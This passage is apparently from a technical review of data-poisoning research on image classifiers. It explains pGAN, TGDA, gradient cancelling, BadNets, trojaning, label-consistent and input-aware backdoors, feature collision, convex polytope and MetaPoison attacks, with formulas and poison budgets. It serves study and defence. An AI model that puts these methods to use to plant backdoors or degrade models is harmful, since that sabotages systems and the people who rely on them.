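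The attacker sets $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 to choose how much weight to give to avoiding detection. At $\alpha = 1$, the classifier has no effect on the generator, and pGAN becomes an ordinary GAN that imitates the genuine images. At $\alpha = 0$, nothing keeps the poison close to the genuine images. In a test on two overlapping clouds of points, poison made at $\alpha = 1$ matched the cloud whose label it carried. At 0.2 it had moved towards the other cloud but still lay near genuine points, and at 0 it lay far from the overlap. Against logistic regression, the poison did a lot of damage at 0 and very little at the higher values.

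pGAN trains its three networks in turns. In each cycle of the digit experiments, the discriminator took four steps, then the classifier four and the generator one. The discriminator always does better than chance, because useful poison has to differ from genuine data. Training therefore can't be stopped at the point where the discriminator can only guess, as it can in an ordinary GAN.

pGAN needs no second derivatives, because the generator never calculates how poison changes the trained classifier. Only the part of $W$ with the poison in it depends directly on the generator, so the generator raises the loss on its own images, in the hope that the classifier will make mistakes on clean images as it adapts to them. A flexible network might instead memorise odd images and leave its other answers alone. The discriminator may reduce this risk by keeping the poison among genuine images, where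 it is harder to fit separately.

The attacker also has to choose $\lambda$ carefully, because the generator's gradient from the classifier is weighted by $(1-\alpha)\lambda$ and its gradient from the discriminator by $\alpha$. In one experiment, $\alpha$ was 0.2 and $\lambda$ ranged from about 0.05 to 0.47. At the low end, the classifier's weight was about 0.04, a fifth of the discriminator's, so the generator learned mainly to produce data that looked genuine, and its poison did little damage. At $\lambda = 0.42$, the classifier's weight was about 0.34, and the poison was much more effective. Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues therefore recommend training the generator with a large $\lambda$, even if the attacker will later insert only a little poison. However, their pseudocode omits $\lambda$ from the generator's update, so it is unclear how much this weighting explains the result.

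### What pGAN achieved

The main experiment used a classifier that distinguished 3s from 5s, with 500 training images of each. The poisoned images were labelled "5" and replaced genuine 5s. The defender used another 500 trusted images of each digit to build an outlier detector, which removed any training image too far from its nearest trusted neighbours. The researchers set it to keep about 95% of genuine images. For every $\alpha$ of 0.1 or more, the detector removed a smaller fraction of the poison than of the genuine images, because the generator avoided unusual shapes.

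With $\alpha = 0.1$, the most damaging of the five settings, the error rose from 2.5% to more than 12% when poison made up 40% of the training data. Because the poison replaced only 5s, that share means about four in five of the images labelled "5" were fake before filtering. The effect was smaller on pictures of sneakers and ankle boots, although the clean classifier's error was higher there (4.75%).

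Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues compared pGAN with a version of label flipping designed to be harder to filter out, in which they flipped only the labels of images close to the average image of the other class. They expected plain label flipping, which ignores detection, to do more damage than pGAN if the victim used no filter. pGAN raised the error more than the modified version did. It caused only 3s to be misread as 5s, while label flipping also caused the reverse. The comparison shows that pGAN can beat one simple rule when the victim has an outlier detector. It doesn't show how much less effective pGAN is than optimised poison, because back-gradient optimisation took too much computation to run at this scale.

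A further test used all ten digits and 10,000 training images. The researchers trained the generator against a classifier for only 3s and 5s, then used its poison on a ten-class network. With 4% poison, the rate at which the network misclassified 3s as 5s rose from 1.1% to 13.1%. Overall error rose only slightly. About one digit in ten is a 3, so twelve extra mistakes per hundred 3s add about 1.2 percentage points. The poison made up a much larger share of the images labelled "5". A random 10,000 MNIST images include about 900 5s, so 400 poisoned images would be between 30 and 45% of that class, depending on whether they replaced genuine 5s.

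The same paper tested how the size of the training set matters. The researchers kept the share of poison at 20% and increased the training set for 3s and 5s from 1,000 to 10,000 images, so the poison count rose from 200 to 2,000. The gap between the poisoned and the clean classifier shrank, which they attribute to a model being more stable when it is trained on more data. On the line, a fixed share of poison did the same damage at any size, but it did less damage to this network as the training set grew, so an attacker would have needed a growing share to keep the damage constant.

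### Anticipating the victim's response

Lu and colleagues' 2022 attack combines a generator with the gradient that pGAN leaves out. They describe poisoning as a Stackelberg game, in which the attacker leads by choosing the poison and the victim follows with its best reply by training. To decide how to change a poisoned sample, the attacker multiplies Mei and Zhu's formula for convex learners by $\partial L/\partial w$, the effect of the parameters on the clean loss. Lu and colleagues use the conjugate gradient method to avoid inverting the Hessian in that formula. The method repeatedly improves a guess at the vector $v$ that gives $\partial L/\partial w$ when multiplied by the Hessian, and it needs only Hessian-vector products. The formula strictly applies only where the training loss has zero slope, so it is an approximation for a network that stops training before reaching such a point.

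Lu and colleagues called the attack total gradient descent ascent (TGDA). Its generator takes a labeled image and returns an altered image with the same label. They first train the generator to reproduce ordinary images. Without this preparation, the attack lowered the three-layer network's accuracy by 0.57 points instead of 1.50. During the attack, a copy of the victim takes 20 training steps for each update of the generator. With one step per update, accuracy fell by 1.01 points, and with none it fell by only 0.02, so even a rough forecast of the victim's training made the attack much more effective.

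At 3% poison, TGDA lowered the CNN's accuracy on MNIST by 1.11 percentage points. It lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18, a deeper network, on CIFAR-10 by 5.54 points from a clean accuracy of 94.95%. These were the largest losses among the attacks compared, but they were small given the computation required. The run against ResNet-18 took 162 hours on eight graphics processors.

Lu and colleagues report that even adding as many mislabelled images as there were clean ones lowered the accuracy of the two MNIST networks by only 0.1 and 0.07 points. This result is hard to reconcile with the fixed rule they give for their main label-flipping test, which relabels 3s as "7", for example. Under such a rule, half of all 3s would be labelled "7", and the network could only guess between the two labels. The figures are more plausible if the wrong labels were spread over many classes, so that the correct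 label was still the most common.

TGDA poison transferred best when the attacker used the CNN as the surrogate model. Poison made against the CNN lowered the three-layer network's accuracy by 1.47 points, nearly as much as poison made against that network, and lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 3.22 points. Poison made against logistic regression lowered either network's accuracy by at most 0.27 points. In 2017, poison made against a CNN had worked no better on logistic regression than random wrong labels, but it had barely affected the CNN either.

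### How much poison a chosen model requires

TGDA changed the parameters of the three-layer network by about 55% of their original size and lowered its accuracy by 1.50 points. An attacker who could overwrite the parameters directly lowered accuracy by 20 points with a slightly smaller change of 50%. Very bad models therefore exist at about the same distance from the clean one. In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) asked whether poison could lead training to such a model, and how much poison that would take.

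They begin with the bad model, $w$, and look for data that would keep it in place. Training can settle there only if the gradient is zero, so the poison has to cancel the pull of the clean data:

$$g_{\text{clean}}(w) + \varepsilon\, g_{\text{poison}}(w) = 0$$

Each $g$ is an average gradient, and $\varepsilon$ is the number of poisoned samples divided by the number of clean ones. At $\varepsilon = 1$, half of the training data is poison.

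For logistic regression with two classes, one poisoned sample can resist the clean data only up to a limit. Let $t$ be the score that $w$ gives the sample in favour of its label. The sample's pull in the direction that holds $w$ in place is $t/(1+e^{t})$, which peaks at about 0.28 when $t$ is about 1.28. If $t$ is much higher, the model is already confident and hardly responds to the sample. If $t$ is negative, the sample pulls the other way. The attacker therefore needs at least

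$$\varepsilon \ge \tau = \max\left\{\frac{w\cdot g_{\text{clean}}(w)}{0.28},\; 0\right\}$$

If $w\cdot g_{\text{clean}}(w)$ is 0.14, for example, the attacker needs one poisoned sample for every two clean ones, however the poisoned samples are designed. Squared loss has no such limit, because a sample's influence keeps growing with distance. On the line, a single poisoned point at 200 moves the boundary to 6 even when there are 99 clean points. A filter or a fixed range of allowed values prevents the attacker from using such a distant point.

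In logistic regression, the attacker needs a certain share of poison, rather than a fixed number of samples, to reach a particular bad model whose threshold is above zero. $g_{\text{clean}}$ is an average, so it stays about the same when the owner collects more data of the same kind, and an attacker facing ten times the data needs ten times the poison. A different model might be almost as bad and need less poison. Some need hardly any, because the threshold is zero when the clean data do not push training away from the model.

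For neural networks, crossing the threshold is necessary for an attack to succeed but doesn't guarantee it. Lu and colleagues calculated thresholds between 0.98 and 2.48 for the bad networks they chose, so poison would have to make up 49 to 71% of all training data. They used the two-class formula, which predicted the experimental results better. The minimum they prove for ten classes is about a quarter as high, or roughly 20 to 38% of the data for the MNIST networks.

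They then built the poison by gradient cancelling, which refines an attack that Koh, Steinhardt and Liang had developed to get past data filters. The attacker starts with random clean images, keeps their labels and changes the pixels until the combined gradient at the bad model is as close to zero as possible. This takes less computation than TGDA because the target stays fixed and no model has to be trained during the attack. The victim then trains from scratch on the clean data and poison together.

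The table shows how far each attack lowered test accuracy, in percentage points, when Lu and colleagues added poison equal to 3% of the clean data. The last two rows come from their 2023 paper.

| Attack | Logistic regression, MNIST | Three-layer network, MNIST | CNN, MNIST | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels only | 1.52 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Back-gradient | 2.53 | 0.37 | 0.09 | not run |
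| pGAN | 2.52 | 1.09 | 0.74 | not run |
| TGDA | 2.79 | 1.50 | 1.11 | 5.54 |
| Gradient cancelling, any pixel values | about 23 | 6.10 | 9.55 | 13.73 |
| Gradient cancelling, normal pixel range | 11.28 | 3.25 | 5.87 | not reported |

With 3% poison, far below the thresholds for the chosen models, gradient cancelling did several times as much damage as TGDA, so part of the apparent resistance of neural networks had come from weak attacks. The threshold is the share of poison at which training can arrive exactly at a particular bad model, but accuracy starts to fall well before that. The CNN's accuracy fell by 9.55 points at 3% poison, 20.10 at 10% and 23.80 when there were as many poisoned samples as clean ones, so the damage per poisoned sample was greatest in the first few per cent.

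The larger figures assume poisoned images with pixel values outside the range of the clean images. Clipping every image to the normal range, which saving it as an ordinary image file does anyway, reduces the damage on MNIST by roughly 40 to 50%. Lu and colleagues do not report a result with clipping for ResNet-18 in their main results, and its 13.73-point drop in accuracy probably overstates the damage real image files could do.

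### The strength of the attack on networks trained from scratch

The best of these attacks can do serious harm with a few per cent of poison. A loss of 5.87 points raises the CNN's error rate from 0.87% to 6.74%, nearly eight times as many mistakes. But that attack uses more than a thousand poisoned images, and the attacker knows the clean training data and the structure of the network. TGDA's transfer results suggest that the poison still has some effect when the attacker guesses the structure wrong. None of these experiments shows that a small, fixed number of samples can ruin a network trained on a large dataset, and the tests that varied the size of the training set suggest that it can't.

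A likely reason is that a large network can fit a few odd samples without changing its answers elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues note in their 2025 survey that deep networks can memorise poisoned samples with little effect on ordinary inputs. They raise this because it makes hidden behaviour easier to plant, but it also hinders an attacker who wants the network to get ordinary inputs wrong.

Lower accuracy is also easy to notice. According to *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022), most indiscriminate attacks assume that the victim trains or fine-tunes the model, because a customer who receives a finished model would discover the loss of accuracy when validating it. An attacker who supplies the finished model therefore has to preserve its accuracy on clean data.

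## Backdoors in image classifiers, 2017 to 2020

A company that can't afford weeks of computation may download a trained network or pay someone else to train one. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described a supplier who delivers a backdoored network that still passes the customer's accuracy check. The attacker now aims to control the network's answer at chosen moments instead of reducing its overall accuracy.

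### Stamping, relabelling and training

The attacker copies some randomly chosen training images, stamps the trigger on each copy and gives it the label that the attacker wants the network to produce for the trigger. The attacker then adds the copies to the training set and trains the network on the enlarged set. In this scenario the attacker also controls the training, and Gu and colleagues sometimes had to change the step size or the batch size to make the training work. They then measured the network's error on clean test images and on test images with the trigger.

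Gu and colleagues first attacked an MNIST network with 99.5% accuracy. The trigger was a single bright pixel or a small pattern in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every clean image. They used the single pixel to turn each digit into each of the others, 90 attacks in all. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network gave the attacker's label to at least 99.91% of the images with the trigger. In a harder attack, the network had to label every digit with the trigger as the next digit up, so it still had to recognise the original digit. This worked on more than 99% of images, and the clean error fell slightly, from 0.50% to 0.48%.

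Gu and colleagues' second target was a detector that finds traffic signs in photographs and sorts them into stop, speed-limit and warning signs, which they trained on a set of 8,612 US images. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note on the sign. The network classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of stop signs with these triggers, respectively, as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for a network trained without poisoned data. With the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell much more than the average, from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a customer who checked each class separately might notice. The researchers also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

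The attack on digits worked even when only 10% of the training images had the trigger. That is still a large share, but an attacker who runs the training has no reason to keep it small.

### What survived fine-tuning

Gu and colleagues then considered a customer who downloads the backdoored US traffic-sign network and adapts it to Swedish signs. The customer keeps the convolutional layers, which extract visual features, and retrains the three fully connected layers after them on clean Swedish images in five classes. The adapted network had an accuracy of 74.9% on clean images, slightly higher than the 72.7% of a network adapted from a clean US network. On images with the trigger, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the network adapted from the clean one.

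The trigger still caused errors, but the network classified most signs with the trigger correctly, and the attacker could no longer choose which wrong answer the network gave, since the customer had replaced the old classes. The backdoor survived in part because some neurons in the last convolutional layer responded only to the trigger, and the customer did not retrain that layer. Multiplying the weights that feed these neurons by 20 before releasing the network lowered accuracy on signs with the trigger to 45.1%, but also lowered clean accuracy to 68.3%. The 25% drop in the paper's abstract comes from this strengthened version.

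### An attacker who can only add images

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, dropped the assumption that the attacker runs the training. Their attacker might be an insider on the team that collects images for a face-recognition system, who wants the system to recognise an intruder as an employee with access to the building. The insider does not know the network or the rest of the training data, but can slip in a few images labelled with false names.

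They gave the attacker's budget as a number of poisoned examples. They pointed out that earlier work mostly let the attacker poison a significant share of the training set, such as 20%, which would mean thousands of images or more for a deep network. Their dataset had about 600,000 frames from YouTube videos of 1,283 people. The table gives some of the results for a network trained from scratch.

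| Trigger | Poisoned images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One person's photograph, with slight noise | 5 | 100% |
| Purple sunglasses, medium size | 57 | about 90% |
| Random pattern over the whole image, faint in training | 115 | 97.43% |
| Black-framed glasses, medium size, faint in training | 115 | 22.13% |
| Every glasses pattern tested, faint in training | 577 | over 90% |

The attack with five images works only for variations of a single photograph, so it is closer to a targeted attack than to a backdoor that anyone can use. A trigger that works on any face needs more poisoned images, and the number depends heavily on the trigger's design. Chen and colleagues suggest that the purple sunglasses were easier to learn because they cover more of the area around the eyes. In the faint versions, they mixed the trigger into the training images at low strength (20% for the glasses),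 so a person checking the images would hardly see it, and used a stronger trigger at test time. In the tests with glasses, clean accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of the original 97.83%.

They also tried real glasses on five friends. This attack required both real photographs and edited images in the training set. With 40 poisoned images, the network always recognised two of the five as the target when they wore the sunglasses. For the other three, the success rate stayed below 100% even with 200 poisoned images.

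Fifty-seven images are just under 0.01% of the 600,000 in the dataset, but they make up a much larger share of the target class. The average person has about 470 images, so 57 poisoned ones would be roughly 11% of the images with the target's name. The victim trained on 90 images per person in each pass through the data, so about ten of the target's 90 would be poisoned. Adding more people to the dataset would lower the overall share but not the share within the target class.

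The counts that recur in the experiments, 57, 115, 577 and 1,154, look like 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.5% and 1% of the 115,470 images used in each pass, rounded down. Chen and colleagues did not vary the size of the training set, so they showed that a small number of images can be enough, but not that the same number would be enough for a larger set.

### Why a backdoor needs less poison

Backdoor attacks need far less poisoned data than indiscriminate attacks. When Lu and colleagues added 1,500 mislabelled images to CIFAR-10, their network's accuracy fell by only 0.16 percentage points. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, needed only about 75 mislabelled images to plant a backdoor in a network of the same family, because those images also contained a trigger.

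An indiscriminate attacker wants wrong answers on ordinary images, while the clean data keep pushing the network towards the right ones. A trigger is a feature that clean images do not have, so they contain no evidence against the attacker's label for it. We can see this in logistic regression. Let $t$ be 1 if an image has the trigger and 0 otherwise, and let $u$ be the weight that the classifier gives to the trigger as evidence for the attacker's label. A training step of size $\eta$ on one image changes this weight by

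$$\Delta u = \eta\,(y - p)\,t$$

where $y$ is 1 if the image carries the attacker's label and 0 if not, and $p$ is the probability that the classifier gives to that label. For a clean image $t$ is 0, so $u$ doesn't change. Suppose that the rest of a poisoned image gives a score of −5 for the attacker's label and that the step size is 0.1. If only $u$ changes, about 60 steps on such images will raise it to 5, where the two labels are equally likely. Ten poisoned images provide 60 steps in six passes through the data, whether there are a thousand clean images or a million.

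This agrees with the threshold Lu and colleagues derived for logistic regression, which is zero for a model that differs from the clean one only in $u$.

In practice, some clean images may contain something like the trigger, such as a yellow patch on a sign, and training on them weakens the backdoor. Many training procedures also shrink all weights slightly at every step. If the number of poisoned images is fixed, a larger dataset means more shrinking between one poisoned image and the next, so the share of images that are poisoned can matter.

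### Rebuilding the training data from the network

The attack by Gu and colleagues requires training data, which people who publish a network often keep private. *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018) showed how to plant a backdoor in a published network without any of its original data. Its main example was a face-recognition network.

The attacker first makes the trigger. They choose its shape, such as a company logo, and then pick an inner-layer neuron with strong connections to the layer before it. Gradient descent then changes the pixels inside the shape until this neuron responds strongly. In one case, the neuron's output rose from 0 to 107.

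Next, the attacker generates images to replace the missing data. For each person the network can recognise, the attacker starts from an average of many public photographs and changes the pixels until the network identifies the image as that person with high confidence. A smoothing step removes sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which the network might otherwise learn as features. Most of the finished images look nothing like the people they represent, but they work as training data because they contain the patterns the network uses to recognise those people.

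Finally, the attacker retrains the layers after the chosen neuron. Each rebuilt image appears once with its own name and once with the trigger and the attacker's chosen name. Half of these images are therefore poisoned, which is no drawback for the attacker because no one else sees them.

When images had the trigger, the altered network gave the attacker's chosen name for 95.5% of those from the original dataset and all of those from another dataset. Its accuracy on clean images fell by 2.6 points, to 75.4%. When Liu and colleagues skipped the rebuilding and trained on other people's faces with the trigger, only 36% of the original images with the trigger got the chosen name, because the network had already learned those faces too well. The method also worked on networks for speech recognition, age estimation, simulated driving and classifying the sentiment of sentences.

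The attacker has to persuade people to use the altered copy, and cannot freely choose what the trigger looks like. Making the trigger fainter also weakens the attack. In one series of tests, the success rate on the original images fell from 98.8% with an opaque trigger to 36.2% with one that was 70% transparent. Liu and colleagues say that their method can attack a very complex network within a day, but they report that one step for the face network, rebuilding the data, took 5,000 minutes (about three and a half days) on a laptop. That is still far less work than training such a network from scratch.

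### Poison with correct labels

An attacker who can only contribute data risks being caught, because a picture of a dog labeled "bird" looks wrong to anyone who checks it. Turner and colleagues put 100 mislabeled images with a trigger among the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. They then trained a separate classifier on 1,024 trusted images and ranked the training images by its loss on them. About 20 of the 300 images with the highest loss were poisoned, enough for someone checking them to discover the attack.

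The obvious remedy, stamping the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, hardly works. Even with the trigger on a quarter of the class's images, the success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. This is because, if the network already recognises a bird from its shape, $p$ is close to 1, so $y - p$ in the formula for $\Delta u$ is close to 0 and the trigger's weight hardly changes.

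Turner and colleagues therefore made the birds harder to recognise before adding the trigger, in two ways. The first uses the generator $G$ of a GAN. The attacker searches for the input numbers $z_1$ that best reproduce a picture from the target class and $z_2$ for a picture from another class, then generates an image part of the way between them:

$$x = G\big((1-\tau)\,z_1 + \tau\, z_2\big)$$

They set $\tau$ to 0.2, which made the image harder to classify but left it looking like its label. (The formula printed in the paper swaps the two weights, but this version fits its figures.) The second method changes the pixels of a real image, within a fixed limit, to raise the loss of a separately trained classifier. The limit they chose is equivalent to changing every colour value by about 5 on a scale from 0 to 255.

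With the second method, 75 correctly labelled images gave a success rate above 50% for half of the classes. The GAN was less effective. Turner and colleagues suggest that its images are blurry and have few clear features, so the network can learn a weak link to the trigger that fails on sharp, ordinary images with conflicting features. The second method changes pixels directly to add features of a wrong class, so the network has to learn a link strong enough to override them. A later paper on defences, *HaS-Nets* (2020), also describes GAN-based poison with correct labels as weaker than ordinary backdoor poison.

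Attacks that use correctly labeled images still have drawbacks. The first ones used a clearly visible trigger, and the owner did not crop or flip the training images, although owners commonly do. When the images were cropped and flipped, a trigger in one corner became almost useless. Turner and colleagues solved this by putting a fainter trigger in all four corners, but then needed at least 300 poisoned images, or 0.6% of the training set. The attacker also needs a surrogate model to make the images hard to classify. The attack still worked, though less well, when the surrogate had a different design and different training data from the owner's model.

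Accuracy on clean images did not visibly change unless every training image of the target class had the trigger. The network then relied on the trigger alone and misclassified all clean images of that class. The backdoor stays hidden only if the training set includes enough clean images for the network to learn what the class normally looks like.

### A different trigger for every image

Each of these backdoors uses the same trigger on every image, so a defender can search for a single pattern that makes the network assign many different images to the same class. Nguyen and Tran (*Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, 2020) removed this weakness with a generator $g$ that takes an image and produces a trigger for that image only.

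They trained the generator and the classifier together. For each training image, they chose at random between three tasks. In 10% of cases, the image received its own trigger and the attacker's label. In another 10%, it received a trigger made for a different image and kept its correct label, which teaches the classifier to ignore triggers on the wrong image. The remaining images stayed clean. To stop the generator from producing the same trigger every time, Nguyen and Tran added a second term to the classification loss:

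$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert}{\lVert g(x)-g(x')\rVert}$$

This term is large when two different images, $x$ and $x'$, receive similar triggers.

Unlike in the 2017 attack by Yang and colleagues, the attacker controls both networks and trains them to lower the same classification loss, so they can be trained with ordinary gradients instead of by solving a bilevel problem.

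On CIFAR-10, the classifier had a clean accuracy of 94.65% and gave the attacker's label to 99.32% of images with their own trigger. It still gave the correct label to 88.16% of images with a trigger made for another image. The attack's success rate was also above 99% on MNIST and on a set of German traffic signs. Both additions were necessary. Without the training on mismatched triggers, a trigger made for one image worked on almost any other, and a standard detector found the backdoor easily. Without the extra loss term, the generator gave every image the same trigger. The classifier then had to learn two different labels for the same input, and its accuracy stayed at 10%.

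As in *BadNets*, the attacker has to control the whole training run, and must also run the generator on every image they want misclassified. A sticker prepared in advance would probably not work, because the trigger depends on the rest of the picture. Nguyen and Tran also concede that their triggers look unnatural. They did not test whether the attack would work for someone who could only add images made by a finished generator to the training data.

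*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that many of the classic tools for cleaning data or reconstructing triggers work against a reusable patch but still work poorly when the trigger changes with the image. Researchers have also extended backdoors from classification to object detection, video and models that combine images with other kinds of data. Some attackers now plant backdoors by editing a network's parameters or flipping bits in the hardware that stores them. These methods need no poisoned samples, so inspecting the training data cannot reveal them.

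## Correctly labelled poison that changes one prediction, 2017 to 2021

In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses one input in advance, called the target, and tries to change the network's prediction for it. The attack needs no trigger, so it can work where a backdoor would be hard to use, such as at a staffed security desk or on an email that someone else writes. An attacker who controls the labels can add a copy of the target with the wrong label, which the network will memorise. Between 2017 and 2021, researchers worked on the harder case in which other people label every training image correctly.

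### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, wanted to explain a network's predictions by finding the training examples that caused them. They used the influence function, an older tool from statistics, which estimates how the loss on a test image $z_t$ changes if a training example $z$ counts slightly more:

$$I(z, z_t) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_t,\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$$

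The gradient on the right gives the direction in which the training example moves the parameters. The inverse Hessian of the average training loss determines how far they move, given the opposing effect of the other examples, and the gradient on the left gives the effect of that movement on the loss for the test image. To find how to alter a training image, an attacker replaces the gradient on the right with its derivative with respect to the image's pixels.

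Koh and Liang point out that this attack is mathematically equivalent to the earlier attacks on SVMs and other convex learners. They made it practical for a large network by training only the last layer. The earlier layers, called the feature extractor, came from Inception v3, a network already trained on more than a million labelled photographs from ImageNet. If the feature extractor stays fixed, or frozen, training the last layer is ordinary logistic regression, which is convex.

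The last layer learned to tell dogs from fish using 900 images of each, and it classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For each of these 591, Koh and Liang altered training images in small steps and retrained the layer after every step. Altering one training image changed the prediction for 57% of the 591 test images, altering two changed it for 77%, and altering ten changed it for all but one.

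The changes were so small that the altered image still rounded to the same 8-bit colour values as the original. No one could see the difference, but saving the image as an ordinary file would erase it, so the attacker would have to supply the unrounded values.

Such small changes worked because the feature extractor amplified them. The pixels moved by less than 1% of the average distance between an image and the centre of its class, while the features moved by about that full distance. The attack also pushed the image's features in directions where the other training images hardly vary.

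A simplified case shows why those directions matter. Suppose that a last layer with squared loss has a weight $u$ for one feature, and that only this weight changes. The feature has the value $a$ in the poisoned image, and the layer's score for that image misses its label by $r$. Let $v$ be the average squared value of the feature in the $n$ clean images, plus any penalty on large weights. Training then moves the weight by

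$$\Delta u = \frac{a\,r}{a^2 + n\,v}$$

If $v$ is zero, the layer fits the poisoned image however many clean images there are, just as it would learn a backdoor trigger. If $v$ is 0.001 and $a$ is 1, the weight makes 36% of that move with 1,800 clean images but only 5% with 18,000. Koh and Liang did not vary the size of the training set, but they expected the attack to be harder on a larger one.

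The influence formula describes very small changes. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, warn that it can be inaccurate when a whole group of training examples changes, because the parameters may then change a lot. Retraining after every step limits this error, but it is practical only when training takes as little compute as fitting one layer.

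### Feature collision

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, found a simpler attack that needs no Hessian and no knowledge of the training data. The attacker does need the feature extractor $f$, which is often public. They choose a target $t$, such as a photograph of a fish, and a base image $b$ from the class they want the network to give it, such as a dog. They then look for a poisoned image

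$$p = \arg\min_x\; \lVert f(x) - f(t)\rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert x - b\rVert^2$$

The first term brings the image's features close to those of the fish, and the second keeps its pixels close to those of the dog. Each round of the search takes a gradient step on the first term, then moves the image part of the way back towards the dog image. A person labels the result "dog". When the last layer learns to give this label to features that match the fish's, it also labels the fish "dog".

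Shafahi and colleagues repeated the dog-and-fish test with 1,099 targets, and a single poisoned image worked every time. The network's confidence in the wrong label was typically above 99%, while its overall accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points on average. The attack still succeeded every time after they limited the change to two levels on the 0–255 colour scale, a difference that an ordinary image file can store.

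They warn that a perfect success rate is not generally possible. The last layer had 2,048 weights and was trained on only 1,801 images, so it could fit all of them exactly, including the poisoned one. In the formula above, there was always some direction in which $v$ was zero. Another test, with three classes, also had more weights than training images, so neither test shows whether one poisoned image would be enough in a much larger training set.

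The attack failed when the victim retrained all the layers (end-to-end training). Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a small network already trained on CIFAR-10, which they trained for ten more passes on the same data plus the poison. The poisoned image had exploited flaws in the early layers, which the extra training corrected. The image's features moved back among those of its own class, while the target's features stayed where they were.

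To keep the poison and the target together, the researchers mixed a copy of the target into each base image at 30% strength before optimising the image. They also used many different base images, so that the network could not easily learn to separate all of them from the target. With 50 poisoned images, or 0.1% of the training set, they made the network classify a chosen bird as a dog in about 60% of attempts. When they tried to have airplanes classified as frogs, they succeeded for 53% of random targets and for 70% of the 50 airplanes that the network had recognised with the least confidence. In a case they examined closely, the attack failed if they left out the overlay or the optimisation, or if they used a single base image for all the poison.

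### Surrounding the target

Feature collision also depends on knowing the victim's feature extractor, because two images with the same features in one network can have different features in another. An attacker can look for an image that collides with the target in many surrogate models, but the image must then meet so many conditions that the target becomes visible in it. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) shows an example in which almost a whole fish appeared in a picture of a hook.

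Zhu and colleagues replaced the collision with a looser condition. If several poisoned images surround the target in feature space, any linear classifier that gives them all the same label must give the target that label too. For example, suppose a classifier divides a line at one point. If it gives poisoned images at 4 and 8 the same label, it must also give that label to a target at 6. A single poisoned image at 5.8 is closer to the target but does not guarantee its label, because the boundary might fall at 5.9.

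With more features, the target has to be a weighted average of the poisoned images, with weights that are not negative and add up to one. The set of all such averages is a convex polytope. For $m$ surrogate feature extractors $f_i$ and $k$ poisoned images $p_j$, the attacker minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\big\lVert f_i(t) - \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_{ij}\, f_i(p_j)\big\rVert^2}{\lVert f_i(t)\rVert^2}$$

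while keeping every pixel within a fixed distance of the base image. The weights $c_{ij}$ can differ between surrogates, so the target need not be at the same place inside each polytope.

In the experiments, five poisoned pictures of ships were meant to make a network classify a chosen picture of a frog as a ship. The attackers used 18 surrogate models of six designs, and the victims retrained the last layer of their networks on 500 images. Feature collision never succeeded more than half of the time, while the convex polytope attack had a success rate close to or above 50% against most networks, including some with designs that were not among the surrogates. Five images are 1% of this training set but 10% of its ships. The attack allowed changes of up to 25.5 colour levels, which can leave obvious noise.

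The guarantee assumes fixed features, and the attack almost always failed when the victim trained all the layers. Zhu and colleagues then surrounded the target with poisons in the features of several layers at once. This raised the success rate above 60% against networks with the same designs as the surrogates, but the attack still transferred poorly to GoogLeNet, whose design was less similar.

The objective also reaches its minimum as soon as the target touches the edge of the polytope, where a small difference between networks can leave the target outside. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) instead places the target at the centre by giving all the poisoned images equal weight. The attack is faster, and its reported success rate is about 50% higher against some victims.

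### Looking two training steps ahead

All these feature-based attacks start from an extractor that already exists. A victim who trains from random parameters has none when training begins. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, therefore went back to the bilevel problem and to differentiating through training, which Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues had done over 60 to 200 steps. Huang and colleagues used only two:

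$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \alpha\nabla_\theta L(D\cup P,\theta_0), \qquad \theta_2 = \theta_1 - \alpha\nabla_\theta L(D\cup P,\theta_1)$$

$$P \leftarrow P - \eta\,\nabla_P\, L_a(t,\theta_2)$$

$D$ is the clean data and $P$ is the poisoned images. $L_a$ is low when the network assigns the attacker's label to the target, and $\eta$ is the size of the change to the poison.

Two steps can be enough because the last steps often contribute most of the gradient. In the example of the classifier on a line, where the remaining distance halved at each step, the last two steps contributed 0.075 of the total gradient of 0.1. Simulating more steps can even make the attack less effective, because the attacker does not know the victim's random starting parameters or the order of the images, and poison that fits one simulated training run too closely fails in another.

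Huang and colleagues dealt with this uncertainty by averaging the gradient over 24 surrogate models at different stages of training. After each change to the poison, every surrogate trained for one more pass through the clean data. Surrogates that finished training restarted from new random parameters. The poison therefore had to work at any stage of training and from many sets of initial parameters.

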